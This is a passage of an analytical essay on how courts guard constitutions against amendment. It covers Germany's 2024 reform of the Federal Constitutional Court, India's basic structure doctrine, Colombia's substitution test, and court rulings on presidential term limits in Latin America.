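### If one chamber cannot elect a judge

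Electing a judge takes a two-thirds majority in the chamber responsible for the seat. A party with a little over a third of the votes can therefore keep a seat from being filled. A companion law, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetzes und des Untersuchungsausschussgesetzes* (2024), created a way round this:

1. A judge's term ends, and the responsible chamber has two months to elect a successor. It may start up to three months before the term ends.
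2. If it fails, it must ask the court for proposals. The court can also make them unasked, so a chamber cannot stall by staying silent.
3. The proposals do not bind the chamber, but they start a period of three months.
4. After that, either chamber may fill the seat, still by two thirds, and the first to succeed settles the matter.
5. The new judge counts as elected by the chamber originally responsible, which also elects the next successor.

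If the court needs about a month for its proposals, the responsible chamber has roughly six months in which only it can fill the seat. In the meantime the outgoing judge normally stays on. The former constitutional judge Andreas Paulus (2024) explains in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* why this is tolerable only for a while. A senate needs six judges for a quorum, and no judge may join a case midway, so a senate that expects to lose members hesitates to open major proceedings.

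The mechanism fails if the same kind of minority blocks both chambers. Karpenstein thinks this very unlikely, because the Bundesrat's members come from state governments, which are usually coalitions and take office after elections held at different times. If only one chamber were blocked for a long time, the other could end up choosing the whole court, which would weaken the balance between federation and states that the split election is meant to secure.

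### The two-thirds rule stayed in the statute

Parliament did not write the two-thirds requirement for electing judges into the Basic Law. The Bonn law professor Heiko Sauer pointed out to the Bundestag's legal affairs committee, in *Sachverständige Stellungnahme* (2024), that a future majority could therefore lower the requirement by ordinary law and then elect judges on its own. The Bundesrat could object, but a majority of the Bundestag's members could override the objection unless two thirds of the Bundesrat backed it.

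The sponsors deliberately left the two-thirds rule for electing judges out of the constitution. Paulus reports that they wanted to be able to lower the threshold if a minority of more than a third used it to keep seats empty. If the rule were in the constitution, the same minority could veto its repeal. The election of February 2025 made this concern less theoretical, because the three sponsoring groups still in the Bundestag won 413 of its 630 seats, seven short of two thirds. An attempt to elect judges failed that July, but the Bundestag filled the seats in September.

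Many former constitutional judges wanted the rule entrenched. Dieter Grimm called it the real guarantor of the court's success because it makes government and opposition agree on candidates both can accept. Paulus would also have entrenched it, arguing that the substitute election already deals with blockades. Karpenstein adds that the threat need not come from extremists. In the United States, ordinary parties lowered the Senate's threshold for confirming judges to get past a deadlock. The sitting judges took no position, and Sauer suspects they could not agree.

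A government with a simple majority in the Bundestag could protect itself from adverse rulings without a majority on the court. The court's sixteen judges serve twelve-year terms, so about five seats fall vacant in a four-year parliamentary term, and the Bundestag fills half of them. Replacing all the judges it elects would normally take three parliamentary terms. But a senate that divides four to four cannot find a violation of the constitution, so the four judges whom the Bundestag elects to a senate could protect the government if they voted together. The government could act faster by changing the voting rule, which also remains in the statute. If a ruling against the government required six votes out of eight, three loyal judges could block it.

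This makes the case for entrenchment strong, though the sponsors' worry about vetoes is reasonable. The Bundesrat proposed requiring its consent for changes to the court's statute, a compromise that addresses both concerns fairly well. Paulus would have limited this requirement to the rules on electing judges and on majorities within the court, so that routine reforms were not held up. In a real blockade, a majority could still have lowered the threshold, but the Bundestag could not have done so alone. The Bundestag passed both bills without this change.

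### Whether two thirds could undo the reform

The explanatory notes to the Bundestag bill cite Article 79(3) as the reason a simple majority can no longer change the new rules. This seems to be a mistake for Article 79(2), which contains the two-thirds requirement. Sauer states that parliament can amend the new provisions under the usual procedure.

Article 79(3) almost certainly does not protect most of the rules on the Federal Constitutional Court, since nothing in Articles 1 or 20 requires sixteen judges, a twelve-year term or retirement at 68. Even if parliament wrote the two-thirds rule for judicial elections into the Basic Law, it could probably still be amended, because the court held in 1998 that the Basic Law does not require such a majority for electing the states' own constitutional judges, though it may be desirable.

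The binding force of the court's rulings has a better claim to protection. Karpenstein notes that the court derives it from Article 20, which subjects the other branches to the constitution and the law. An amendment that freed the government from obeying rulings would leave little of that principle. It is less clear whether Article 79(3) prohibits abolishing the court. Lawyers can argue that a parliament is not really bound by the constitution if no judge can review what it does. But other democracies manage without a constitutional court, and in 1970 the court's majority allowed a body appointed by parliament to replace judges in one field.

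The most likely attack would be less blatant. A party with two thirds of the votes in both chambers could enlarge each senate from eight judges to fourteen and cite the workload. Under the lenient test of 1970, that could pass as a technical change made for appropriate reasons. A stricter court could look at the purpose and find a breach of the separation of powers. It would have to act quickly, perhaps by an interim order, or the new judges might help decide whether their own seats were lawful.

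## India's basic structure doctrine, a limit inferred by judges

India's constitution of 1950 has no eternity clause, but its Supreme Court has annulled several amendments because of their content. Germany's court, which has a written clause to apply, has never done so. Under Article 368 of India's constitution, an amendment needs a majority of all members and two thirds of those voting in each house of parliament. On some subjects, including the higher courts and the states' seats in parliament, at least half of the state legislatures must also agree.

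The conflict between parliament and the court began over land. After independence, state governments broke up large estates, and landowners sued, citing their fundamental rights to property and equality. Parliament responded in 1951 with the First Amendment, which created the Ninth Schedule, a list of laws that courts could not annul for violating fundamental rights. The court upheld that amendment the same year and upheld a longer list in 1964.

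### From Golaknath to Kesavananda

The Golaknath family owned about 500 acres in Punjab and lost most of it under a state law. On 27 February 1967 the Supreme Court held in their case, by six votes to five, that parliament could not use an amendment to take away or abridge any fundamental right. Five of the six judges reasoned that an amendment counts as a "law" under Article 13, which voids any law that abridges those rights. They applied the rule only to future amendments, so existing land reforms survived. The rule was fairly predictable, but it protected property rights as strongly as free speech.

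Indira Gandhi's government soon ran into the court over property. In 1970 the judges annulled its nationalisation of the banks. An amendment to abolish the payments promised to India's former princes then failed in the upper house that September, as The New Indian Express' *When Parliament said no* (2026) recounts. The government tried to end the princes' privileges by presidential order instead, and the court annulled that too. Gandhi called an early election, won more than two thirds of the seats in the lower house in March 1971, and set about amending the constitution:

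- The 24th Amendment declared that parliament could amend any provision and that Article 13 did not apply to amendments.
- The 25th Amendment stopped courts from reviewing whether the state paid enough for property it took. It also shielded certain redistributive laws from the rights to equality, freedom and property, and barred courts from asking whether a law that claimed to be redistributive really was.

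Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, had already sued over the state's land reforms, and his case became a challenge to these amendments. Thirteen judges of the Supreme Court of India heard it over 68 days. *Kesavananda Bharati Sripadagalvaru and Ors Vs State of Kerala and Anr* (1973), decided on 24 April, overruled Golaknath and accepted that parliament could amend fundamental rights. But seven of the thirteen judges held that parliament could not alter the constitution's "basic structure or framework".

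H. R. Khanna cast the deciding vote. The other six judges in the majority would have restricted parliament more tightly, and the six dissenters would not have restricted the content of amendments at all. Khanna argued that the word "amendment" implies that the old constitution survives the change without losing its identity. This argument is narrower than the argument from delegation, though it leads to a similar conclusion. Khanna also drew on Dietrich Conrad, a German scholar who had lectured in India in 1965 on implied limits to amendment, with the fall of the Weimar Republic in mind.

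In practice, the government won almost everything it wanted. The court upheld the 24th Amendment and nearly all of the 25th, striking down only the part that stopped courts from checking whether a law was really redistributive. The government could easily obey a limit that blocked so little, but judges could use it in later cases.

### Judges under pressure, 1973–1977

The chief justice decides which judges hear which cases, and by convention the post goes to the most senior judge. The day after the ruling, the government broke the convention and chose A. N. Ray, who had dissented, over three more senior judges who had been in the majority. Those three, J. M. Shelat, K. S. Hegde and A. N. Grover, resigned. The minister Mohan Kumaramangalam defended the choice in parliament, arguing that a government could consider a judge's outlook.

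In June 1975 a high court found Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice, annulled her 1971 election to parliament and barred her from office for six years. Within two weeks the government declared a state of emergency and began jailing opponents. Parliament then passed the 39th Amendment, which declared her election valid and the high court's judgment void. It came into force on 10 August, a day before the Supreme Court was due to hear her appeal.

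On 7 November four of the five judges annulled the clause. The fifth, M. H. Beg, read it as leaving the court free to decide the appeal. Khanna found that the clause violated the principle of free and fair elections, and Y. V. Chandrachud found that it put one person above the law. Chandrachud and K. K. Mathew had both dissented in 1973 but now applied the basic structure doctrine as binding precedent. The court still upheld Gandhi's election, under electoral rules that parliament had retroactively rewritten.

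Three days later, Ray assembled thirteen judges to reconsider Kesavananda. Of the seven judges who had created the doctrine, only Khanna was still on the court. Four of the six dissenters remained, and the other eight judges had joined since. Nani Palkhivala, who had argued the 1973 case against the government, objected that nobody had asked for a review. Ray replied that the state of Tamil Nadu had asked for one, but the state's lawyer denied it. On 12 November Ray dissolved the bench without a ruling. Nobody knows how the thirteen would have voted, and the doctrine may have survived only because Ray, its chief opponent on the court, had prepared so badly.

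The judges gave way in a case that mattered more to the government, which had suspended the right to go to court to enforce personal liberty. Nine high courts still let prisoners argue that their detention was illegal, but the Supreme Court overruled them on 28 April 1976. The attorney general had conceded that, on the government's view, there would be no remedy even if an officer killed a detainee out of malice. Ray, Beg, Chandrachud and P. N. Bhagwati accepted that view, and only Khanna dissented. In January 1977 the government made Beg chief justice instead of Khanna, who was the most senior judge after Ray, and Khanna resigned.

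Three of the judges who voted for the government in 1976 had also heard the election case. The outcomes may have differed partly because losing in 1976 would have hurt the government more. Gandhi stayed in office after the court annulled the 39th Amendment, whereas a ruling for the detainees could have freed thousands of the government's opponents, so the election case is weaker evidence of judicial courage than it looks.

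### The 1977 election and Minerva Mills

Parliament passed the 42nd Amendment in late 1976, while many opposition leaders were in jail. Section 55 provided that no court could question an amendment "on any ground" and that parliament's power to amend had no limits. Section 4 extended the protection for redistributive laws to laws pursuing any of the constitution's social policy goals. Another provision required two-thirds of the judges hearing a case to agree before a statute could be annulled.

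No court ruled on section 55 during the emergency. In January 1977 Gandhi called an election, although parliament had already extended its own term and might have done so again. The Congress party lost in March to the Janata party, an alliance of its opponents. By then Khanna had left the court, so none of the seven judges of the Kesavananda majority remained. The new government restored some of the courts' powers and went back to choosing chief justices by seniority. It also proposed requiring a referendum to change certain basic features, but Congress still controlled the upper house and blocked the proposal, and section 55 stayed in force.

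The challenge came from the owners of a nationalised textile mill. In Minerva Mills (1980), the Supreme Court of India declared section 55 void unanimously and section 4 void over Bhagwati's dissent. Chandrachud, by then chief justice, held that parliament's limited power to amend was itself a basic feature, so parliament could not use that power to make it unlimited. This reasoning blocks two-step amendment, which many written clauses leave open. It is also circular, because the court used the doctrine to annul a ban on using the doctrine. But any court facing such a ban has to rule on its own jurisdiction, even if it accepts the ban.

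Gandhi had returned to power in January 1980, so the judges were challenging a sitting government. But over the previous three years both main parties had spent time in opposition, and Gandhi's opponents had also been in prison. If Congress had won in 1977, the court would have considered section 55 under Beg, who in 1973 had denied that parliament's power had any such limit. The judges might still have defended the doctrine, as some former dissenters had in 1975. The habeas corpus ruling gives reason to doubt that they would have, and voters probably did more than the judges to save the doctrine.

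Later politics also helped, because no party won a majority of the lower house at any election from 1989 to 2009. Governments that needed allies to pass ordinary laws could rarely consider attacking the constitution.

### Deciding what is basic

The judges of 1973 gave overlapping lists of basic features, all meant as examples. Chief Justice S. M. Sikri named the supremacy of the constitution, republican and democratic government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism. Shelat and Grover added the unity of the nation and the dignity of the individual. In the election case, Chandrachud proposed judging other possible features by their place in the constitution, their purpose, and what would happen to the constitution without them.

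Even when judges agree that a feature is basic, they have to decide whether an amendment damages it or merely adjusts it. Later cases have turned largely on that:

| Year | Amendment | Feature at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Part of the 42nd, letting tribunals replace review by the high courts | Judicial review | Annulled, 7–0 |
| 2006 | Four amendments on caste quotas in public employment | Equality | Upheld with conditions, 5–0 |
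| 2015 | 99th, on judicial appointments | Judicial independence | Annulled, 4–1 |
| 2022 | 103rd, reserving places for poorer people outside the existing quota groups | Equality | Upheld, 3–2 |

In 2022 all five judges treated equality as part of the constitution's basic structure, but they disagreed over whether parliament could exclude poor people from lower castes from a quota for the poor on the grounds that other quotas already covered them. Parliament could hardly have predicted from the word "equality" how the court would rule.

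An open list is useful because a government can design an amendment around a closed one, and nobody in 1973 would have thought to forbid an amendment that settled one politician's election dispute. The Supreme Court of India also used the doctrine to close a loophole in 2007, when it held that laws added to the Ninth Schedule after 24 April 1973 were open to challenge. But the court often tells parliament what is forbidden only after parliament has acted, and a judge who dislikes an amendment has many principles to choose from. Judges could also use that freedom for their own benefit, a danger that became concrete in 2015.

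### The ruling on judicial appointments

The constitution says that the president, who acts on the government's advice, appoints judges after consulting the chief justice and other judges. In 1993 the Supreme Court read "consulting" to mean that the judges' view prevails. Since then a collegium, a group of the most senior judges, has in effect chosen higher-court judges. The motive is easy to understand after the events of 1973 and 1977, but the constitution does not mention a collegium. B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting, had told the Constituent Assembly that giving the chief justice a veto over appointments would be dangerous.

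The 99th Amendment replaced the collegium with a commission of six: the chief justice, the two next most senior judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons". The prime minister, the chief justice and the leader of the opposition would choose the eminent persons. No member of either house voted against the amendment in 2014, and the required number of states ratified it.

On 16 October 2015 the court annulled it by four votes to one, in the Supreme Court of India's *Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association and another versus Union of India*. The majority's argument had three steps:

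1. Judicial independence is part of the basic structure.
2. Independence depends on how judges get their posts.
3. Judges must therefore have the decisive say in appointments, which the commission would have taken from them.

J. Chelameswar, the dissenter, rejected the last step. He held that the basic feature was that the executive must not have absolute power to appoint judges, and that a commission with three judges among its six members met that requirement. He also criticised the collegium's secrecy, because the public could not learn why it chose or rejected anyone. Kurian Joseph, who voted with the majority, agreed that the collegium lacked transparency.

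The dissent is more persuasive on principle. Many independent courts do not choose their own members, and India's did not before 1993, so it is difficult to see how the judges' decisive say in appointments could be part of the constitution's original identity. The judges were also deciding a dispute about their own power. No neutral bench was available, because every judge of the court had some interest in the outcome, but that was a reason to intervene as little as possible.

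The majority's objections to the commission's design were stronger. Under the accompanying statute, any two members could veto a candidate. The challengers told the Supreme Court of India that two eminent persons, possibly with no legal background, could defeat a unanimous recommendation by the three judges. The judges could also have used the veto to block a government loyalist, but a government willing to leave seats empty could have used it to weaken the court. Parliament could have changed the veto rule by simple majority. Germany's 2024 reform partly fixed the same weakness in its own system. The commission was also to recommend the most senior judge as chief justice only if it considered that judge "fit", so senior judges could have been passed over again, as they were in 1973.

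These were reasons to annul the statutory veto or insist on firmer safeguards, but they did not require the court to restore the collegium system, which nobody had written into the constitution. The government complied with the ruling, but it has often delayed appointments that the collegium recommended, so judges have less control over their own selection than the judgment implies.

### The amendments of 2024–2026

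The doctrine still divides officials. In April 2025 the then vice-president, Jagdeep Dhankhar, said that the constitution recognised no authority above parliament. That June the chief justice, B. R. Gavai, said that the constitution was supreme and that parliament could not alter its basic structure. Governance Now's *The Constitution cannot be altered* (2026) quotes Abhay Oka, a retired Supreme Court judge, as saying that Kesavananda had "saved democracy in India".

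Two pending bills could test the doctrine. The 129th Amendment Bill would hold national and state elections at the same time, which means cutting short the terms of some state assemblies. The lower house voted 269 to 198 to introduce it in December 2024, according to Shankar (2026) in *Coming soon*. That is well short of the two thirds the bill needs to pass. Outlook India's *After Delimitation Bills, Centre Sets Eyes On One Nation, One Election* reports that the committee examining the bill was still consulting in early December 2026, though its chair said it could report within a month if parliament asked. Opponents argue that the bill damages federalism and democracy. But India's first elections after independence were simultaneous, so separate elections are unlikely to count as a basic feature, and opponents have a stronger argument against the shortened assembly terms.

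The 130th Amendment Bill looks more vulnerable. It would remove a prime minister, chief minister or other minister held in jail for 30 consecutive days on serious charges (Mishra, 2026, *JPC examining bill to remove PM, CMs gets extension*). Supporters say that nobody should govern from a cell. Critics reply that investigators answering to the national government could bring down an opposition-led state government without a conviction. In July 2026 a parliamentary committee obtained more time to report on the bill.

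A third measure, the 132nd Amendment Bill, has already passed parliament and must now be ratified by the states. It gives every state 50 per cent more seats in the lower house, freezes the states' shares until 2051 and prepares for a one-third quota for women. The Hitavada's *Historic* (2026) reports that the lower house passed it on 1 December by 363 votes to 166, ten more than it needed. The upper house passed it two days later by 177 to 65, according to The New Indian Express' *With Rajya Sabha nod, Parliament passes Delimitation Bill linked to women's reservation* (2026).

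Lawyers could invoke basic features to defend or attack the freeze. It serves federalism by protecting southern states, whose populations have grown more slowly, from losing influence. It also makes a vote in a fast-growing northern state count for less, which is hard to reconcile with equality. Any challenge will have to wait, because courts can review an amendment but not a bill, as the constitutional expert Ulhas Bapat points out in Divya Marathi's *विधेयकाला आव्हान देता येत नाही* (2026).

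## Colombia's test of whether an amendment replaces the constitution

Colombia's 1991 constitution has no unamendable provisions, and Article 241 allows the Constitutional Court to review amendments "only" for procedural errors. The court nevertheless annuls amendments because of their content. *La doctrina de la sustitución de la constitución en colombia*, by Silva and Contreras, describes this conflict. India's judges did not face it in 1973, because their constitution then had no provision on reviewing amendments.

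The court's power matters more because Colombia's constitution is fairly easy to amend. Congress must approve an amendment in two consecutive sessions, the second time by a majority of all members of each house. A president with a reliable coalition can often get that majority without the opposition.

### From procedure to competence

For its first decade the court accepted the restriction. Moreno Millán (2021), in *La tesis de los límites competenciales al poder de reforma*, dates the change to 2003. That July, in ruling C-551, the court reviewed a law calling a referendum on political and budget reforms that President Álvaro Uribe wanted. The judges argued as follows:

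1. The court must check whether the amending body followed the correct procedure.
2. No procedure is correct if the body using it lacks competence, meaning the legal authority to take the decision.
3. The constitution grants competence to "reform" it, and a reform leaves the same constitution in force.
4. An amendment that substitutes a different constitution therefore has a procedural defect, however many people voted for it.

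The second step is the doubtful one. A town council that declares war by a proper majority has exceeded its authority, but few people would call this a procedural mistake. If "procedural" covers every excess of authority, the drafters' word "only" excludes very little. The third step resembles Khanna's argument in India about the meaning of "amendment" and also relies on the distinction between constituent power and the amending power.

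The court's examples of forbidden amendments were extreme ones that would turn the democratic state into a dictatorship, a totalitarian state or a monarchy. The judges let most of Uribe's questions go to the voters, so the government had little reason to fight the new limit, much as in Kesavananda.

Later that year, in *Sentencia C-1200/03* (2003), the Corte Constitucional said it would ask whether the amending body had usurped the people's role by replacing all or part of the constitution. It would not ask whether an amendment contradicted an earlier constitutional principle, since amendments often do. In theory, this test is harder for a challenger to meet than the one under Germany's eternity clause, because an amendment can badly damage a principle and still leave the same constitution in place.

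The court gradually turned the idea into a test with the form of a syllogism:

1. Identify an element essential to the constitution's identity. The judges must derive it from the constitution as a whole, so that they do not make a single article unamendable.
2. Establish what the amendment puts in its place.
3. Compare the two, and annul the amendment only if the result is a different constitution.

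### A second term, 2005

Colombia's 1991 constitution barred anyone who had been president from holding the office again. In December 2004 Congress amended it to allow two terms, consecutive or not, and applied the change to the sitting president. One challenger, Eusebio Clavijo, objected that nobody had proposed re-election in the 2002 campaign, so Congress was changing the terms of the job for the person who held it. The interior minister replied that the court had no power to review the amendment's content, and that a president would still face a fixed limit. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-1042/05* (2005) records both arguments.

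According to Notife's *Aprobaron en Colombia la reelección del presidente*, the nine judges deliberated for 29 days over 18 lawsuits, while Uribe's approval rating was about 70 per cent. They upheld presidential re-election in ruling C-1040 on 19 October 2005. Jaime Araújo and Alfredo Beltrán were among the dissenters.

The essential elements at stake were the separation of powers, checks and balances, equality and the rule of law. The amendment doubled the time one person could govern, but it gave the presidency no new powers and left the bodies that supervise it intact. It also required a law to guarantee fair conditions for rival candidates. The majority concluded that Colombia would have the same constitution with a longer possible presidency. In the later *Sentencia C-1057/05* (2005), the Corte Constitucional treated the guarantees for rivals as indispensable to the validity of re-election.

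The judges did annul one clause. It required the Council of State, the highest administrative court, to write the rules if Congress failed to pass the law on fair conditions in time or the Constitutional Court struck that law down. The majority held that this put a court in the place of the legislature and so replaced the separation of powers. The clause would have operated once, for a few months. It is odd that the judges found that this temporary power changed the constitution's identity but a second presidential term did not.

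Uribe won again in 2006. Two years later the Supreme Court convicted Yidis Medina, a former member of Congress, of taking a bribe for her vote on the amendment, a case mentioned in El Venezolano Houston's *El Congreso colombiano eliminó la reelección presidencial*. A bought vote is a procedural defect in the ordinary sense, but the constitution allows only one year to challenge an amendment, and the amendment stood.

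### A third term, 2010

Uribe's supporters then collected signatures for a referendum on a third term, and Congress passed a law calling it in 2009. The court reviews such laws automatically, before anyone votes. On 26 February 2010, in ruling C-141, it annulled the law by seven votes to two. Most of the reasons in the Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado No. 9* (2010) are procedural:

- The promoters spent more than six times the legal limit and took individual donations of up to almost thirty times the limit, using a separate association to handle the money.
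- Congress started work without the official certificate that the campaign had obeyed the rules.
- The text that citizens signed would have let a president return only after a term out of office. A Senate committee changed it to allow immediate re-election.
- The lower house met at five past midnight under a decree that the government did not publish until that evening.

The judges also applied the substitution test. They found that a third term would replace the separation of powers, the rule that presidents alternate and serve fixed terms, equality, and the principle that laws are general and not made for one person. *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020) summarises the ruling as finding that three terms, consecutive or not, would let a president amass enough power to transform the system.

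For example, a president may replace two of the central bank's five full-time directors in each four-year term, and so can choose two directors in one term, a majority of four in two terms, and all five in three. If control over independent bodies turns one constitution into another, the court had grounds to reject a second term in 2005. Twelve years in power are plainly more dangerous than eight, but the test does not establish when that danger amounts to a new constitution.

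Jorge Pretelt and the court's president, Mauricio González, dissented. As a private citizen in 2005, González had asked the court to dismiss Clavijo's suit, arguing that all constitutional rules have the same rank and judges cannot test one against another. Both dissenters were chosen from lists that Uribe drew up, but so was a third judge, who voted with the majority. The Senate chooses all nine judges, and Colombia's president nominates candidates for only three of the seats. The Supreme Court and the Council of State nominate candidates for the other six.

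### Why Uribe complied

Uribe accepted the ruling publicly the same day. His motives can only be inferred, but defying it would have been difficult. The presidential election was three months away and the referendum had not taken place, so he would have needed the electoral authorities to hold an unlawful vote and then register an unlawful candidate. The procedural findings also made it hard to present the ruling as a political veto, because his own supporters had broken the spending rules.

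Uribe also had less to lose than many presidents in that position. His former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, was ready to run and won easily in June, so the governing coalition kept power. Landau and Dixon argue that courts succeed most often when they are strong and independent and parties or civil society help enforce their rulings. Colombia largely fitted that description, even though Uribe's intelligence service had illegally spied on senior judges. A president who had no acceptable successor, or who feared prison after leaving office, might have behaved differently.

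### Civil servants and the judges' own governance

Ramírez Cleves (2025), in *Limits and methodological criteria for the substitution of the Constitution doctrine*, counts ten rulings up to 2021 in which the court used the doctrine to annul all or part of an amendment. Several of these amendments had little to do with dictatorship. In 2009 the court annulled one that gave permanent posts to temporary civil servants without a competitive examination. Congress tried again in 2011 with an examination in which more than five years' service earned 70 of the 100 points, and the court annulled that amendment too. Both amendments were unfair to outside applicants, but they replaced the constitution only under a very broad definition of its identity.

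The judges have never published a list of essential elements, and they do not always use the three-step test. Ramírez Cleves finds that they sometimes weigh two essential principles against each other, as they did with peace and victims' rights when reviewing the amendments that carried out the peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas. Sometimes they ask whether an amendment benefits a single person or group. That question is useful against an amendment written for one president, but being able to choose between methods gives judges more freedom.

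Critics saw that freedom at work in 2016. The year before, Congress had passed what Santos's government called a balance-of-powers reform. It abolished presidential re-election, undoing the change that the court had allowed in 2005, and provided that only a referendum begun by citizens or a constituent assembly could restore it. It also reorganised the judiciary, and the court struck down much of that part in two rulings:

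| Ruling | What the reform would have done | Ground for annulment |
|---|---|---|
| C-285, June 2016 | Replaced the council that administers the judiciary, whose members the high courts chose, with a new council and a professional manager | Judicial self-government and the separation of powers |
| C-373, July 2016 | Created a commission, elected by Congress, to investigate senior judges and the attorney general | Judicial independence and the separation of powers |

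The judges had an interest in both cases because they had a vote in choosing the old council and the new commission could have investigated them. The lower house committee that already handled accusations against judges had a reputation for acquitting everyone, and in 2015 a member of the Constitutional Court was accused of seeking a bribe.

The second ruling is easier to defend, because a hostile Congress could have used the commission to intimidate judges. But the old system also left accusations to Congress. In the first case, the presidents of the three high courts would have sat on the new council, alongside representatives of other judges and court employees. The change would at most have weakened judicial self-government, which the doctrine is supposed to allow.

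Cruz Rodríguez, in *Rigidez constitucional ¿flexible?*, argues that the court created the doctrine both to prevent the concentration of power and to defend its own institutional position. García-Jaramillo and Gnecco-Estrada (2016) go further in *La teoría de la sustitución*, describing a shift from protecting the constitution to annihilating the legislature's power to amend it. That is too strong, because the court has left most amendments alone. But in its 2016 rulings, as in India's 2015 judgment on judicial appointments, judges used an implied limit on amendments to decide how others may govern the judiciary.

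### Nicaragua and Honduras

Elsewhere in Latin America, judges loyal to a president have used similar reasoning to remove term limits. Nicaragua's constitution barred consecutive re-election and allowed no more than two terms in a lifetime. Both rules barred President Daniel Ortega, who had also governed in the 1980s, from running again, and he lacked the votes in parliament to amend them.

Ortega's allies went to the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court instead. They argued that the term limits, which parliament had added to the 1987 constitution in 1995, were an unconstitutional amendment because they violated fundamental rights. On 19 October 2009 the chamber agreed unanimously. Landau and Dixon explain that three of its six members belonged to the opposition, but they were not invited to the session and pro-government judges took their places. Ortega won the next election and enough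 seats to abolish the limits by amendment.

The argument used in Nicaragua at least concerned an amendment, whereas the Honduran ban on re-election was part of the original 1982 constitution, and Article 374 prohibited amending it. Article 374 also barred amendments to itself, so unlike most such clauses it was protected against two-step amendment. In 2009 the army removed President Manuel Zelaya, whose opponents accused him of planning a constituent assembly to lift the ban.

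In April 2015 the constitutional chamber annulled both the ban and the provisions that made it unamendable, holding that they violated political rights and free expression. Congress had dismissed four of the chamber's five judges in December 2012, when Juan Orlando Hernández was its speaker. Hernández was president by 2015 and won a disputed second term in 2017. Landau and Sheppard (2015) note in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits* that the forces behind Zelaya's removal had themselves come to see the ban as an obstacle.

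The ruling is hard to reconcile with the theory behind implied limits. If the makers of the constitution outrank those who amend it, a court created by the constitution has no authority to annul part of the original text. Even so, a ban on all re-election is unusually strict, and Landau and Dixon consider the Honduran decision a somewhat less clear attack on democracy than the Nicaraguan one.

### Bolivia and El Salvador

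President Evo Morales of Bolivia asked voters in February 2016 to let him run for a fourth consecutive term, and lost narrowly. His allies then argued in the constitutional court that the term limits in the 2009 constitution, which his own government had promoted, violated international law. Their argument had three parts:

1. The American Convention on Human Rights protects the right to stand for election and lists the grounds on which a law may restrict it, such as age, residence and a criminal conviction.
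2. Previous service as president is not on the list.
3. Bolivia's constitution gives priority to human rights treaties that offer more generous protection than it does.

The court accepted this in November 2017. Voters elect its members, but from lists drawn up by congress, which Morales's party dominated. Four of the seven judges elected in 2011 had worked in his administration. Morales ran in 2019 and resigned that November after a disputed count, mass protests and a call from the army commander to step down.

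In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies won more than two thirds of the seats in the legislative assembly in 2021. On 1 May, its first day, the new assembly dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber and installed replacements that night. The constitution barred anyone who had been president in the "immediately preceding" term from running, and it made alternation in the presidency unamendable. On 3 September the new judges ruled that the bar referred to the term before the current one, so a sitting president in a first term could run again. Bukele ran again and won in February 2024.

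His party then changed the constitution's text as well. Previously, one assembly had to approve an amendment and the next had to ratify it after an election. In January 2025 the assembly changed this rule so that three quarters of a single assembly could pass an amendment without an intervening election. On 31 July it used the new procedure to allow indefinite re-election, lengthen the presidential term from five years to six and abolish the second round of voting. The vote was 57 to 3, and the constitutional chamber did not stop the changes.

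### Abusive judicial review

Landau and Dixon define abusive judicial review as judges using constitutional interpretation to intentionally attack the minimum core of electoral democracy. In the weak form, judges uphold what the government has done. Courts in Venezuela in 2009, Ecuador in 2014 and Bolivia in 2015 let presidents loosen or abolish term limits through the easiest amendment procedure, even though these constitutions required a harder one for fundamental changes. In the strong form, judges make the change themselves, as in Nicaragua in 2009 and Bolivia in 2017.

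Court rulings appeal to governments partly because foreign critics and domestic opponents may hesitate to condemn a ruling when they would condemn a decree with the same effect. The strong form also works when amendment is impossible. Ortega lacked the votes, Morales had lost a referendum, and the Honduran constitution forbade the change outright. An unamendable term limit may therefore make the court a more valuable target, because only a friendly ruling can get round the limit while appearing legal.

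Intent is the hard part of the definition because judges do not announce it. Landau and Dixon infer it from control of the court, weak reasoning and other attacks on democracy at the time. They contrast abusive rulings with a 2003 decision in Costa Rica, where the Supreme Court removed a lifetime ban on re-election with similarly poor arguments, but an older rule against consecutive terms remained and nobody was dismantling other checks. The contrast is sensible, but it means an observer cannot identify an abusive ruling from its text alone.

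Favorable court rulings do not always keep a president in office. Senegal's court let Abdoulaye Wade seek a third term in 2012, but voters defeated him. In Ecuador, protests helped persuade Rafael Correa not to run in 2017, and a referendum the next year restored term limits.

### Whether re-election is a human right

The human rights argument had little support outside the courts that accepted it. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, studied the question in 2018 at the request of the Organization of American States. It found that states' practices on term limits varied too much to establish a right to re-election, and that the dangers of indefinite rule would normally justify restricting candidates.

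Colombia then put the question to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention. In an advisory opinion of June 2021, the court held that indefinite presidential re-election is not a human right. It reasoned that the convention's list of permitted restrictions does not stop a state from limiting presidential terms, and that indefinite re-election is incompatible with representative democracy. Two judges dissented.

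The opinion removed the best legal argument for the Bolivian ruling, but it could not change who sat on national courts. Three months later, El Salvador's new judges allowed Bukele to run again. They could argue that they had approved only a second term, not indefinite re-election, but the 2025 amendment removed that defence. *The Threat to Latin American Term Limits* (2025) still treats rights-based attacks on term limits as a danger across the region.

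### The same doctrine in different hands

Bolivia's constitutional court reversed itself in December 2023, citing the Inter-American opinion and holding that nobody could serve more than two terms. By then Morales had fallen out with President Luis Arce, a former ally, and the ruling kept Morales from returning to office. The ruling was legally sounder than the 2017 decision, but it helped the sitting president just as much as that decision had.

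A government can also benefit when judges reject implied limits. In 2015 opponents of Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, argued that the power to amend had implied limits that protected democracy. The Supreme Court disagreed, and the amendment made it possible for Kagame to stay in office until 2034. The Colombian doctrine would have given Rwanda's judges a reason to stop the amendment, but judges in Nicaragua used a version of it to remove a term limit. In both countries the president's control of the court predicts the result better than the legal theory does.

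Drafters could try to let judges use the doctrine to block new amendments but not to annul established rules. Colombia's one-year deadline for challenges partly does this. A similar deadline in Nicaragua would have required an honest judge to dismiss a 2009 challenge to a 1995 amendment. But the Honduran judges disregarded a clause that expressly forbade the change they made, so there is little reason to think a deadline would have stopped them.

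## Democratic objections to judges who strike down amendments

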